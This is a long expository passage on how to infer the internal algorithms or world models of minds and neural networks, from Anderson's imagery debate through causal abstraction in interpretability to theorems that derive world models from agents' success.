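Anderson generalised these examples into a proof. He described a theory as a set of possible representations and three kinds of processes. *Encoding*, *E*(*S*), turns a stimulus *S* into a representation. *Transformation*, *T*(*I*), turns a representation *I* into another representation, and *decoding*, *D*(*I*), turns a representation into a response.

To copy a picture theory, one needs a function *f* that translates each picture into a description. Different pictures must have different descriptions, and there must be a computable way to translate back, written *f*⁻¹. The processes of the copy are then:

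*E*\*(*S*) = *f*(*E*(*S*)), which encodes the stimulus as the description of its picture;

*T*\*(*x*) = *f*(*T*(*f*⁻¹(*x*))), which translates the description *x* back into a picture, transforms the picture and describes the result;

*D*\*(*x*) = *D*(*f*⁻¹(*x*)), which translates the description back into a picture and gives that picture's response.

The copy starts with the description of the original theory's first picture. If it has *f*(*I*), the description of a picture *I*, its next step gives *f*(*T*(*I*)), because translating *f*(*I*) back gives *I*. It therefore has the description of the correct picture at every step and ends with the same response. It also takes the same time if each of its steps takes as long as the corresponding step in the original.

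Anderson applied this to another rotation task, in which people see a tilted letter and decide whether it is normal or a mirror image:

| Process | Picture theory | Description theory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Encoding | Record the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares | List its lines, their lengths and angles, and the tilt of the letter |
| Transformation | Turn the grid by a small angle | Change the recorded tilt by the same angle |
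| Decoding | Compare the upright grid with a stored one | Compare the upright description with a stored one |

If each step turns the letter by 10 degrees and takes 20 milliseconds, a letter tilted by 120 degrees takes 12 steps, or 240 milliseconds, in both theories. Under the general recipe, the description theory would rebuild the grid at every step, but here it can change a number instead. Anderson found the description theory slightly more plausible than the picture theory he had copied.

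The states of these two theories correspond one to one and change in the same way, like the Cartesian and polar versions of the ant's home vector. In both theories, the letter passes through the same series of orientations, so that part of the explanation holds whether images are pictures or descriptions.

Anderson thought psychologists should keep testing theories. An experiment that refutes one theory also refutes every theory that makes the same predictions, and he thought no existing theory explained all the findings about imagery. He also thought evidence about efficiency might show whether the mind uses one kind of representation or several. For example, some experiments suggested that people match complicated shapes as quickly as simple ones, but take longer to match complicated verbal material than simple verbal material. If a single code could process everything equally fast, it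 would be odd for the mind to slow down only for words. Even so, this difference would not show that the code for shapes is picture-like.

Hayes-Roth (1978) rejected Anderson's conclusion in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, partly because he doubted that an invertible function always connects the states of two theories. For instance, the description "the cup is to the left of the plate" fits many pictures and does not specify the distance between the objects. Experimenters could test a theory in which people store only such descriptions by asking them how far apart the cup and plate were. Anderson's proof does not cover theories like this, because they lose distinctions that the picture theory keeps. The proof applies only if descriptions can include everything in the picture, which Anderson believed was generally accepted.

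Hayes-Roth also denied that a propositional theory deserves equal credit just because someone can make it fit results that support images. The objection is reasonable when one theory predicts a result and another is adjusted to fit it afterwards. Anderson agreed that successful predictions count, but said that they support a representation together with its processes. In his view, psychologists had often found their predictions intuitive because they were thinking of pictures, and had not derived them from the picture theory.

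### Same answers, same algorithm

The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, who had long argued against picture-like images, also criticised Anderson's proof in 1979. Anderson answered both critics that year in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery*. Pylyshyn wanted a computer model of thinking to do more than give the same answers as a person. He called two systems *weakly equivalent* if they behave the same way, and *strongly equivalent* if they also use the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations. In Marr's terms, a claim of strong equivalence is about the level of representation and algorithm.

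The main kind of evidence that Pylyshyn thought could establish strong equivalence was *relative complexity evidence*, which is evidence about which problems are harder for a system and by how much, as measured by response times, for instance. A program that multiplies 7 by 30 by adding up thirty 7s will take about twice as long to multiply 7 by 60, while a program that uses long multiplication will take about the same time for both. If a child's response times follow the pattern of one program and not the other, that is evidence about the child's algorithm. Sternberg's straight line and the times for mental rotation are evidence of the same kind. Pylyshyn's other kinds of evidence included errors and signs of intermediate stages in a person's work.

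Response times are evidence about an algorithm only if we know which operations are basic. A machine with a built-in multiplication circuit might take equally long to multiply any two numbers. Pylyshyn called a system's fixed set of basic operations and resources its *functional architecture*. He argued that a theory's assumptions about this architecture need independent evidence, because otherwise a theorist could match any pattern of response times by choosing convenient basic operations.

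Anderson's proof relies on such a choice. To guarantee the same response times, the copy must translate a description into a picture, rotate the picture and describe it again in the time the original takes to rotate the picture once. Anderson admitted that knowledge of the brain might rule this out, but said nobody had such knowledge. The factorial tests of memory search work because selective influence limits what the rival theories may assume. An equally definite limit on how quickly the mind can change pictures and descriptions could make experiments on imagery more decisive.

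Pylyshyn proposed a test of whether an operation belongs to the architecture. A fixed operation should work in the same way whatever a person believes or wants, a property he called *cognitive impenetrability*. Suppose people rotated an imagined block more slowly after learning it was made of lead. They would presumably be using their knowledge of how heavy objects move, so the extra time would not show that the mind contains a picture that can only turn slowly. If no belief or goal affected the speed, a fixed operation would be more plausible, but it might operate on either pictures or descriptions.

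*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that relative complexity evidence cannot decide between rival programs unless researchers can also link the programs' states to brain states. This claim seems too strong for programs whose running times grow at different rates, such as the two for multiplication, as long as researchers can justify their assumptions about the basic operations. It is more convincing for theories like Anderson's, which have the same number of steps and the same time for each step.

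Anderson accepted that direct observation of the brain could settle the matter, for example by revealing a grid of activity on its surface that matched the picture of an object. The physiological evidence he had was much less direct. Damage to the right half of the brain tends to affect spatial tasks, and damage to the left half tends to affect language. But each half might store propositions about different things, or both might use the same propositions for different tasks. Kosslyn later used brain imaging to support his theory of picture-like images, and philosophers still dispute how much the imaging adds to the behavioural evidence.

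## A neural network that compares two relations

Anderson thought that observing the brain directly could settle disputes that behaviour could not. Researchers can already observe everything inside an artificial neural network. Atticus Geiger and several groups of colleagues have used this access to study a task that psychologists had long treated as a test of abstract thought.

The task presents two pairs of objects. The right answer is "yes" if the objects match within both pairs or within neither, and "no" if they match within only one. The answer is "yes" for two circles and two squares, and also for a circle with a star and a square with a triangle. It is "no" for two circles and a square with a triangle. The answer depends only on whether the same relation holds within each pair. The psychologist David Premack introduced a well-known version in 1983. In most experiments, participants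 see one pair, such as two diamonds, and choose between a pair whose objects match and a pair whose objects differ.

According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, humans and chimpanzees succeed at comparing two relations, while other primates and some other species, such as pigeons, have not. Two-year-old children can do it, but like chimpanzees they need some explicit help from symbols.

Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, describe a more mixed record. Chimpanzees succeeded only if they had first practised judging single pairs. Crows also succeeded after training on simpler tasks, a result Geiger, Harding and Icard do not mention. Preschool children struggled in one study, while infants matched relations in another. The ability to judge a single pair is much more common. Bees learn it in a few trials, and pigeons,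 crows and baboons can apply it to new objects, though animals may need hundreds to tens of thousands of trials.

Premack suggested that comparing two relations might require a kind of symbolic thought that only language makes possible. Other psychologists drew a similar conclusion from tasks that use a single pair of objects. They argued that a creature needs something like the symbol "=", which applies to any two objects, to recognise sameness in objects it has never seen. Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues object that this reasoning can become circular. If success proves that bees and newborn babies have symbols, then symbols are so common that they cannot explain why some of these tasks are so much harder than others.

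### The circuit that psychologists would infer

A natural hypothesis is that a successful child or animal judges each pair separately and then compares the two judgments:

```
object 1 ──┐
           ├── same? ── B₁ ──┐
object 2 ──┘                 │
                             ├── same? ── answer
object 3 ──┐                 │
           ├── same? ── B₂ ──┘
object 4 ──┘
```

Each "same?" gate outputs 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise. B₁ records whether the first pair matches, and B₂ whether the second does.

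A system does not need all of this to answer correctly. Suppose the objects appear one at a time. After the first two, the system's state must depend on whether they matched, because if two squares come next, the answer is "yes" in one case and "no" in the other. So the system needs a state that corresponds to B₁. It never needs one for B₂, because once the fourth object has appeared, only the answer matters. If all four objects appear together, as they did for the networks below, the system does not need a state for B₁ either.

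### Learning to compare new objects

In 2001 the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that standard neural networks could not learn a general rule for sameness, even for single pairs. Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues agree that the networks in this debate failed, but blame the way researchers had coded the objects. Typically, each object or property had its own input unit. If a unit is always at zero during training, training never changes the connections leading from it, so they still have their random starting values when the network is later given an object that uses that unit.

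Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues instead coded each object as a list of random numbers, so that every object used all the input units. A network can then compare two objects by subtracting one list from the other and adding up the sizes of the differences. For example, (0.2, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.4) differ by 0 and 0.3, so the total is 0.3. The total is zero only if the objects are identical, and this holds even for objects that the network has never seen.

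The researchers trained networks on examples and tested them only on new objects. For single pairs, the networks needed at least 1,000 examples to become nearly perfect. For two pairs, a network with one layer of units between input and output needed almost 100,000 examples, and one with two such layers needed more than 20,000. People in related experiments usually see between a few dozen and a few hundred examples.

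Earlier practice helped the networks, as it had helped the chimpanzees. The researchers trained a network on single pairs, then used three copies of it, one for each gate in the circuit. The combined network compared two pairs better than chance before it had seen any examples of that task, and was nearly perfect within 2,000 examples. But the researchers had connected the copies by hand, so the experiment does not show that a network would find this arrangement itself.

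These results refute the claim that a system needs built-in symbolic operations to succeed, but they don't show whether training produces something equivalent. Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues acknowledge that a defender of symbols could say the networks had learned them.

### Swapping one judgment for another

In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) looked for B₁ and B₂ inside networks that had learned the task perfectly. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) describes the general strategy of choosing a candidate algorithm, then searching for a mapping between its states and the network's activity.

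The test is an *interchange intervention*, which copies part of the network's activity from one run into another. Suppose the network first sees two circles and then a square with a triangle, so the answer is "no". In a separate run, the first pair is a star with a heart. If some part of the network holds B₁, copying that part from the second run into the first should make the network treat the circles as different. Both pairs would then count as different, so the answer should change to "yes". The researchers made many of these swaps and counted how often the network's answer agreed with the circuit's. Guessing would agree about 50% of the time.

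When they swapped groups of individual units, the best score was 73%. But a network may spread B₁ and B₂ over the same units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that should answer "true" only if its inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ are both 1. It has two units:

*h*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂

*h*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂

The answer is "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is more than 1.8. For inputs of 0 and 1, the units hold −0.34 and 0.94, so the answer is "false". For two 1s, they hold 0.60 and 1.28, and the answer is "true".

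Copying the first unit's value from the second run into the first run gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the answer stays "false". The answer would be "true" if the first unit stored only the first input, but each unit holds a mixture of both inputs. The mixture is a rotation by 20 degrees, so rotating the two values back recovers *x*₁ and *x*₂. Replacing *x*₁ with its value from the second run and rotating forward again gives unit values of 0.60 and 1.28, and the answer becomes "true", as expected.

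For the larger networks nobody knew the right rotation, so the researchers let a computer search for it. The search adjusted the rotation until the swaps had the effects that the circuit predicted, without changing the network. They did the same for two rival algorithms that also solve the task. One judges only the first pair separately, and the other just copies the first object and leaves all comparisons to the final step. The table gives the best score for each algorithm in any layer:

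| What the swapped part should hold | Individual units | After rotation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether each pair matches (B₁ and B₂) | 73% | 100% |
| Whether the first pair matches (B₁ only) | 64% | 99% |
| Which object came first | 54% | 55% |

The high score in the second row is consistent with the three-gate circuit, because any network that contains both B₁ and B₂ also contains B₁. The third row is evidence against the algorithm that copies the first object, at least if the network stores that object in a way a rotation could reveal.

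Geiger, Wu and colleagues also tried to split the part of the network that held B₁ and find the first object's identity within it. They could not, so the network seemed to store the relation without the objects. The same check had a different result for BERT, a language model they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Swaps alone suggested that part of BERT stored the relation between two words, for example that every dog is a mammal. But that part split almost perfectly into one part for each word, so it stored the two words and not their relation.

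A search that can choose among many rotations might find structure by chance, so the researchers also ran it on untrained networks with random connections. It found no structure in small networks, but its scores rose when the networks had far more units than inputs.

### Causal abstraction and a rival circuit

A simpler causal model is a *causal abstraction* of a more detailed system if interventions on the model correspond to interventions on the system, with matching effects. In symbols,

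*τ*(Run(*L* with change *i*)) = Run(*H* with change *ω*(*i*)).

Here *L* is the detailed system, such as a network, and *H* is the simpler model, such as the three-gate circuit. The mapping *τ* translates the network's states into the circuit's, and *ω* translates changes to the network into changes to the circuit. Changing the network, running it and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the change first and then running the circuit. This resembles a homomorphism, but it also covers what would happen after an intervention.

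Geiger, Harding and Icard designed a small network that the circuit abstracts without any rotation. Each object is a 0 or a 1, and each pair has two units. One unit holds the first object minus the second, and the other holds the second minus the first, with negative results replaced by 0. Both units hold 0 if the objects match, and otherwise one of them holds 1. B₁ is 1 exactly when the first pair's units are equal, and setting both to 0 has the same effect as setting B₁ to 1. The mapping merges the states (1, 0) and (0, 1), which both count as B₁ = 0.

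Trained networks are rarely this tidy, so Geiger, Harding and Icard first allow a *translation*, which redescribes the system's states without losing any information. A rotation is one example, but they also consider far less natural translations. To show what these can do, they introduce a second circuit, called the direct circuit here. Its value D₁ records whether the first pair matches, but nothing later in the circuit uses it. D₂ is the final answer, computed directly from all four objects, and the output copies it.

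Take a circle with a star and then two squares, so the right answer is "no", or 0:

| | Three-gate circuit: B₁, B₂, answer | Direct circuit: D₁, D₂, answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No intervention | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Set B₁ or D₁ to 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Set D₁ to 1 and make D₂ compare only the squares | – | 1, 1, 1 |

The two circuits give the same answer to every input, but the intervention in the second row distinguishes them. Making the three-gate circuit treat the first pair as matching changes its answer, but changing D₁ has no effect on the other circuit's answer, even though D₁ carries the same information as B₁. A researcher who only read the values would find the first pair's relation in both circuits and would not notice that one never uses it.

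This difference disappears if we translate B₁ as D₁, and B₂ as 1 when D₁ and D₂ are equal and 0 otherwise. In the first row, D₁ and D₂ are both 0, so B₂ is 1, as it should be. Setting B₁ to 1 then corresponds to the change in the last row, which replaces both the value of D₁ and the rule for D₂. Every intervention on the three-gate circuit has a counterpart of this kind. So if any translation is acceptable, the direct circuit implements the three-gate circuit, even though it never evaluates the second pair separately.

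### Old and new triviality arguments

The older triviality arguments, the best known of which come from Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992), also rely on mappings this flexible. For example, the three-state machine for divisibility by 3 passes through states 0, 1, 2, 2, 1 and 0 as it reads 10101. A rock warming in the sun passes through six slightly different physical states in six seconds. If we label the first and last of these "0", the second and fifth "1", and the third and fourth "2", the rock has gone through the same sequence as the machine.

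These labels describe only what happened. If the third digit had been 0, the machine would have entered a different state, but the rock would have gone on warming. The rock therefore fails Chalmers's requirement of matching causal relations. He also described a computation's state as a list of values, each of which needs its own part of the physical system, and a rock's successive temperatures do not meet this condition either.

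Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that causal requirements like these are not enough for neural networks if any reversible mapping is allowed. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- One could list all the possible inputs in a sequence, even if it never ended, as one can with all possible texts.
- Two different inputs never produce the same activity in any layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
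- In every layer, each possible answer has some pattern of activity that leads to it.
- The network has enough units and layers to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Given these assumptions, any algorithm for the task is a causal abstraction of the network. Each layer has a reversible mapping under which every swap has exactly the effect it would have in the algorithm. The theorem covers only interventions that use values from actual runs, including runs with earlier swaps, but researchers normally use this kind.

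The proof works by building the algorithm's answers into the mapping, much as Block's conversation table stores its replies in advance. The mapping redescribes the activity in a layer as a list of new values, each of which is enough to identify the whole pattern of activity. A swap combines values from different runs, and the resulting list still contains everything needed to work out the algorithm's answer. If the combination never occurs in an ordinary run, the mapping can assign it to any unused pattern of activity, including one that makes the network produce that answer. There are always enough unused patterns, because a layer has infinitely many more possible patterns than the inputs and swaps can produce.

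### Structure in untrained networks

The theorem proves that these mappings exist, but not that they can be found in practice. Sutter and colleagues therefore used more flexible mappings to repeat the experiment on pairs of objects. With linear mappings, which include rotations, their results resembled those of Geiger, Wu and colleagues. The circuit fitted well in the first layer and much worse in the third. With non-linear mappings, which a second neural network learned, the circuit fitted almost perfectly in every layer. The circuit's apparent location therefore depends on which mappings researchers allow.

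They also tried untrained networks. The theorem does not apply to these, because they cannot do the task. Yet with the most complex mapping, more than 80% of swaps agreed with the circuit. This seems possible because every test included a swap, so the mapping could influence every answer.

Sutter and colleagues found the same problem in Pythia, a family of small language models. The task was to work out who receives something. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm keeps track of which name appears again. Only the two larger of the four models learned the task, but non-linear mappings fitted the algorithm perfectly to untrained versions of all four. For the largest model, a sufficiently complex mapping fitted almost perfectly throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000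 steps. Linear mappings came close to a perfect fit only once the model was fully trained.

Reversible neural networks learned nearly all the mappings just described. They clearly failed only on the algorithm that copies the first object, where scores stayed around 50%. Even there, they could fit 1,000 training swaps almost perfectly but not 1.28 million, which suggests that they were too small. Geiger, Harding and Icard are therefore too broad when they write that Sutter and colleagues found the required mappings strikingly hard to identify, and that even reversible networks with many layers could not learn them. The difficulty of finding a mapping is weak protection against false claims about what a network computes.

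### A comparison with the ant proof

Geiger, Harding and Icard compare the theorem with Piantadosi and Gallistel's proof, and with theorems about what successful agents must have learned about their surroundings. In each case, a system that performs well enough must contain a certain structure. They point out that none of these results restricts the mapping between the system and the structure. The results also don't establish how the system's states take physical form or what those states represent.

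The criticism is fair about mechanism. The ant proof groups brain states only by the behaviour they lead to, so no part of the brain needs to detect what the states in a group share. Researchers need other evidence to learn whether the ant has a part that stores its distance, as the three-gate circuit has a part that stores B₂.

But the two results differ in how much they rule out. Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that conflicting algorithms can perfectly fit the same network, so such a fit is not evidence for one algorithm over another. In the ant proof, behaviour determines the mapping, and 3 steps and 5 steps remain distinct however we redescribe the ant's brain. The proof identifies one minimal structure, but it shows much less about that structure than researchers usually claim about a circuit in a network.

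### Predicting new cases

One way to avoid trivial results is to allow only linear mappings. This would exclude the translation between the two circuits, because no rotation or other linear mapping turns D₁ and D₂ into B₂. But it might also exclude real structure. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols and stored each symbol's position in the size of the values representing that symbol. A linear mapping cannot separate positions stored this way. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because they know of no principled way to decide how complex a mapping may be.

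Geiger, Harding and Icard propose a different remedy. They accept that a system implements an algorithm under any translation, because the translation shows how one could in principle control the system. But they do not think every such claim is an explanation. A good explanation should also predict what the system will do in unexamined cases, including after further learning. If a child who compares shapes and faces really uses the three-gate circuit, she should also succeed with arrows that point up or down, provided she can tell them apart. If she fails, her B₂ stood at best for sameness among faces.

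They cite encouraging evidence from language models. Huang and colleagues (2025) used only linear mappings to locate an algorithm's variables in a model, and this helped them predict how well the model would do on variants of a task. For example, a model that can tell whether a price lies between two numbers might be asked the same question in a different currency.

One of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments also supports the remedy. In their main test on language models, the test sentences were new but the names were not. When they tested with entirely different names, even complex mappings failed for the untrained model. For the trained model, the non-linear mapping still worked perfectly and the linear one fairly well. The main text reports only that the learned mapping failed with new names, but the appendix shows that it failed only for the untrained model.

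The experiment with pairs of objects is less encouraging. Its objects were random lists of numbers, so the test objects were almost certainly new, yet the mapping for untrained networks still predicted more than 80% of the swaps. The mapping was trained on over a million examples and may have learned to compare objects itself. Researchers could still reject the circuit as an explanation of these untrained networks, because without a swap their answers are no better than guesses, whatever the circuit predicts.

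That check would not rule out the direct circuit, which gives the right answer for every pair of pairs, old or new. How quickly a child learns a further task might distinguish it from the three-gate circuit. A child who already judges the second pair separately should quickly learn to report whether that pair matches. A child who goes straight from the four objects to the final answer would have to learn this judgment from scratch, or work it out from the final answer and the first pair.

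## Agents that must have learned how their world works

Geiger and colleagues had to look inside a network to find out how it compared two pairs of objects, but a system's success alone may be enough to show some of what it contains. If an agent can reach any room in a large building, by whatever route is open, it presumably has information about how the rooms connect. Researchers call such information a *world model* if it is enough to predict the effects of the agent's actions. Several theorems derive a world model from success at tasks.

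Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published an early theorem of this kind in 1970, under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator, such as a thermostat, acts to keep conditions steady. According to *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), the theorem establishes much less than its title suggests. The theorem shows that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must always respond to the same state in the same way. Conant and Ashby count this fixed rule as a model, but the rule could be to do the same thing in every state. For example, if a closed window keeps a room's temperature steady in all weather, a regulator that always keeps the window closed may be good, but nobody could learn anything about the weather from it.

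### Agents that cope with change

An agent needs more information if its environment can change. Richens and Everitt proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024) that an agent that makes nearly the best decisions after a wide range of changes must have learned what causes what in its environment.

Suppose 60% of a clinic's patients have an infection. Of these, 90% have a fever, compared with 10% of the other patients. A program can guess fairly well who is infected without any information about causes, by guessing "infected" whenever there is a fever. Then every patient takes a drug that removes fevers. If the infection causes the fever, 60% of the patients are still infected, and the best guess is "infected" for everyone. If the fever caused the infection, only 14% would be infected, the same share as among patients without a fever before the drug, and the best guess would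 be "not infected" for everyone. The original percentages are the same in both cases, so a program that reliably guesses right when told about the drug must have further information about which causes which.

Choices can also reveal exact probabilities if the experimenter mixes the changes in different proportions. Suppose an agent has to guess whether a lamp is on, and the lamp is normally on with an unknown probability *p*. The experimenter leaves the lamp alone with probability *q* and otherwise turns it off. The lamp is then on with probability *qp*, so the best guess changes from "on" to "off" when *qp* falls below ½. If an agent that always makes the best guess changes its answer at *q* = 0.625, then *p* must be 0.8. Richens and Everitt use such switching points to recover a whole network of causes.

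The proof assumes that the agent's decisions don't affect the part of the environment that determines its score, which is true of a program that makes diagnoses but not of one that prescribes treatment. It also assumes that the experimenter knows how the agent's decisions are scored, and that the agent knows which change has occurred. The result holds for almost all environments. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as when a variable affects how much the score varies but not its average.

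If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best possible, the recovered probabilities have small errors, proportional to the agent's shortfall, and some weak causal links may be missing. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to make nearly the best decisions after such changes.

### Reading probabilities off an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues kept the environment fixed and varied the agent's goals. Their environment has a finite number of states, the agent can always see which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. Its *depth* is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least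 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance, where *δ* is its failure rate.

Suppose a button turns on a green light with probability 0.7 and a red light otherwise. A robot must press it ten times, and it can succeed in two ways. It can turn left first and then get green at most *k* times, or turn right first and then get green more than *k* times. The best choice depends on *k*:

| *k* | Chance of at most *k* greens | Chance of more than *k* greens | Best first move |
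| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left |

An experimenter who doesn't know the probability can estimate it by setting the goal for each value of *k* in turn and watching the robot's first move. A perfect robot first turns left at *k* = 7. Subtracting a half and dividing by the number of presses gives an estimate of 6.5/10 = 0.65. With 100 presses, the robot would first turn left at *k* = 70, and the estimate would be 0.695. The robot has to make its first move before it presses the button, so it cannot work out the probability during the test.

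Now suppose *δ* is 0.5, so the robot only has to do at least half as well as possible. It may then turn either way when *k* is 6 or 7, but it must still turn right at 5 and left at 8. The smallest *k* at which it turns left could therefore be 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate would be 0.55, 0.65 or 0.75.

In general, if the true probability is *P*, the error is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

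Ten presses make a goal of depth 21, because each press, each result and the first turn count as sub-goals. For a perfect robot, the error bound is then about 0.14, while the actual error is 0.05. The bound depends on the product of *n* − 1 and 1 − *δ*, so an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate can still reveal an accurate model if its goals are about ten times as deep. But the agent may have learned very little about rare events, because a small error can be large relative to a small probability.

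The theorem doesn't extend to agents that only pursue immediate results. If a robot's only goal is to make the next light green and it can press one of two buttons, it only needs to know which button is more likely to work. It would press the same button whether the probabilities were 0.7 and 0.4 or 0.99 and 0.02. Richens and colleagues proved that even perfect behaviour of this kind places no limits on any single probability.

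They also tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents had learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement. With goals of depth 10, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171 for the least experienced agents and 0.066 for the most experienced. With goals of depth 200, these errors were 0.155 and 0.031. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. However, the agents had been built to learn an explicit model and plan with it, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover an existing model but doesn't test it on agents built without one.

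### Does the agent use the model?

A large table listing the robot's first move for every goal would pass the same test. The experimenter would recover the same estimate of 0.65, although no entry in the table contains a probability. The table also need not be the result of learning, since a programmer could have filled it in.

Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's *policy*, the rule that determines its action for each history and goal, contains enough information to reconstruct the model. They accept that their theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model, for example to plan. The result is still substantial. Researchers can make almost any algorithm fit a neural network by using flexible mappings, but the reconstruction procedure is the same for every agent and has no access to the true probabilities. If it returns accurate ones, the information must have come from the agent.

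An intervention could provide evidence about whether the robot uses the information it stores. If it stores the probability of green in one place and uses it for every goal, changing the stored value from 0.7 to 0.3 should change its first move for several values of *k* at once. No single change to the table would have this effect, just as none would in Block's conversation table. Richens and colleagues worry that such tests are circular, because an agent that responds correctly to changes in its internal information must already have a causal model. But researchers can make the change and see how the agent responds, without assuming that it will respond correctly.

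### Model, goal and policy

The theorem completes a set of three inferences. Suppose button A gives green 70% of the time and button B gives green 40% of the time:

| What we know | What we infer | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model and goal | Policy | The robot wants green, so it will press A |
| Policy and model | Goal | The robot presses A, so it wants green |
| Policy and goal | Model | The robot wants green and presses A, so A is more likely to give green |

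The first inference is ordinary planning. The second is *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries to infer people's goals from their behaviour. Richens and colleagues studied the third. In the last two cases, researchers can learn little from a single choice. They generally need to see an agent act in several environments to work out its goal fully, and pursue several goals to work out its model.

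The second inference also assumes that the robot chooses well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without this assumption. They split an agent into a *reward function*, which gives the value of each action in each state, and a *planner*, which turns a reward function into a policy. Someone who sees only the policy has to infer both. Even complete knowledge of the policy and the environment leaves many possibilities for a robot that always presses A:

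| What the robot wants | How it chooses |
| --- | --- |
| Green | It presses the button most likely to give what it wants |
| Red | It presses the button least likely to give what it wants |
| To press A | It does whatever it wants at that moment |
| Nothing | It presses A regardless |

Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because the planner could be one that ignores the reward. Further observation cannot show which reward function an agent has, because agents with the same policy act the same way in every situation.

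Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces an explanation. In any explanation of the robot, applying the planner to the reward function gives the robot's policy. A short program can then turn that policy into either of the last two explanations in the table, for example by giving a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else. Those two explanations are therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest one. A short program can also turn the first row into the second by reversing both the reward and the planner. So preferring the simplest explanation does not show whether the robot wants green or red.

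The length of a program depends on the language, so the proof covers only languages in which steps such as reversing a reward are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation of a human is considerably longer than the trivial ones. They argue that the sensible explanation would have to specify every human bias in detail, including why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree, both between and within cultures, about which choices are rational.

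This result is compatible with Piantadosi and Gallistel's use of simplicity as a guide to internal structure. All four robots have the same policy, so they have the same minimal machine, and the proof doesn't affect the claim that this machine is unique up to the names of its states. But if someone divides the machine into goals and a method for choosing actions, simplicity gives no reason to prefer the division that people would find sensible. Anyone who infers an ant's motives or a language model's preferences from behaviour makes such a division, and needs a further assumption to support it. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about what others want, so they must share some assumptions that they didn't learn from observation.

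The problem is less serious in the third inference because the experimenter gives the agent its goals and can measure how often it achieves them. Applying the theorem therefore requires only evidence that the agent is competent.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Theorems about success don't show whether networks that perform well in practice meet the theorems' conditions. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes between places in Manhattan where taxis had picked up and dropped off passengers. Each route consisted of a start, a destination and a list of compass directions, and the networks never saw a map. One network trained on shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after random changes to street lengths that simulated traffic, and a third on random walks.

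On ordinary trips between pairs of places that were not in the training data, 96% to 99% of the networks' routes were possible on the real streets. The first network found the shortest route 97% of the time. A simple probe could usually identify the current intersection from the networks' internal values.

But a legal next turn is weak evidence that an agent has learned a map. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs. A program that chooses columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

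They therefore designed two tests based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem. In one, two different routes lead to the same intersection with the same destination ahead, so the network should allow exactly the same continuations after both. In the other, two routes lead to different situations, and the network should accept the continuations that are possible in only one of them after the right route and not after the other. A network accepts a continuation if it gives each turn a probability above 1%. The researchers also replaced some of the networks' turns with random legal ones, as if the driver had met a detour:

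| Routes in training | Legal next turn | Same situation treated alike | Distinguishing continuations found | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% detours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest | 100% | 10% | 20% | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest with traffic | 100% | 5% | 24% | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 50% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

The figures for legal next turns are rounded, and no network was perfect. A perfect network, one that always allowed exactly the legal turns, would pass every test, but a network can come very close to that on single turns and still fail badly on longer continuations.

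Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the routes of the network trained on random walks. They kept the real intersections and added a false street only when the real streets couldn't fit the network's directions. The resulting map had streets that ran in impossible directions and others that would have needed flyovers. They then introduced random mistakes into correct routes at the same rate as the network's own errors. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were not just occasional random mistakes.

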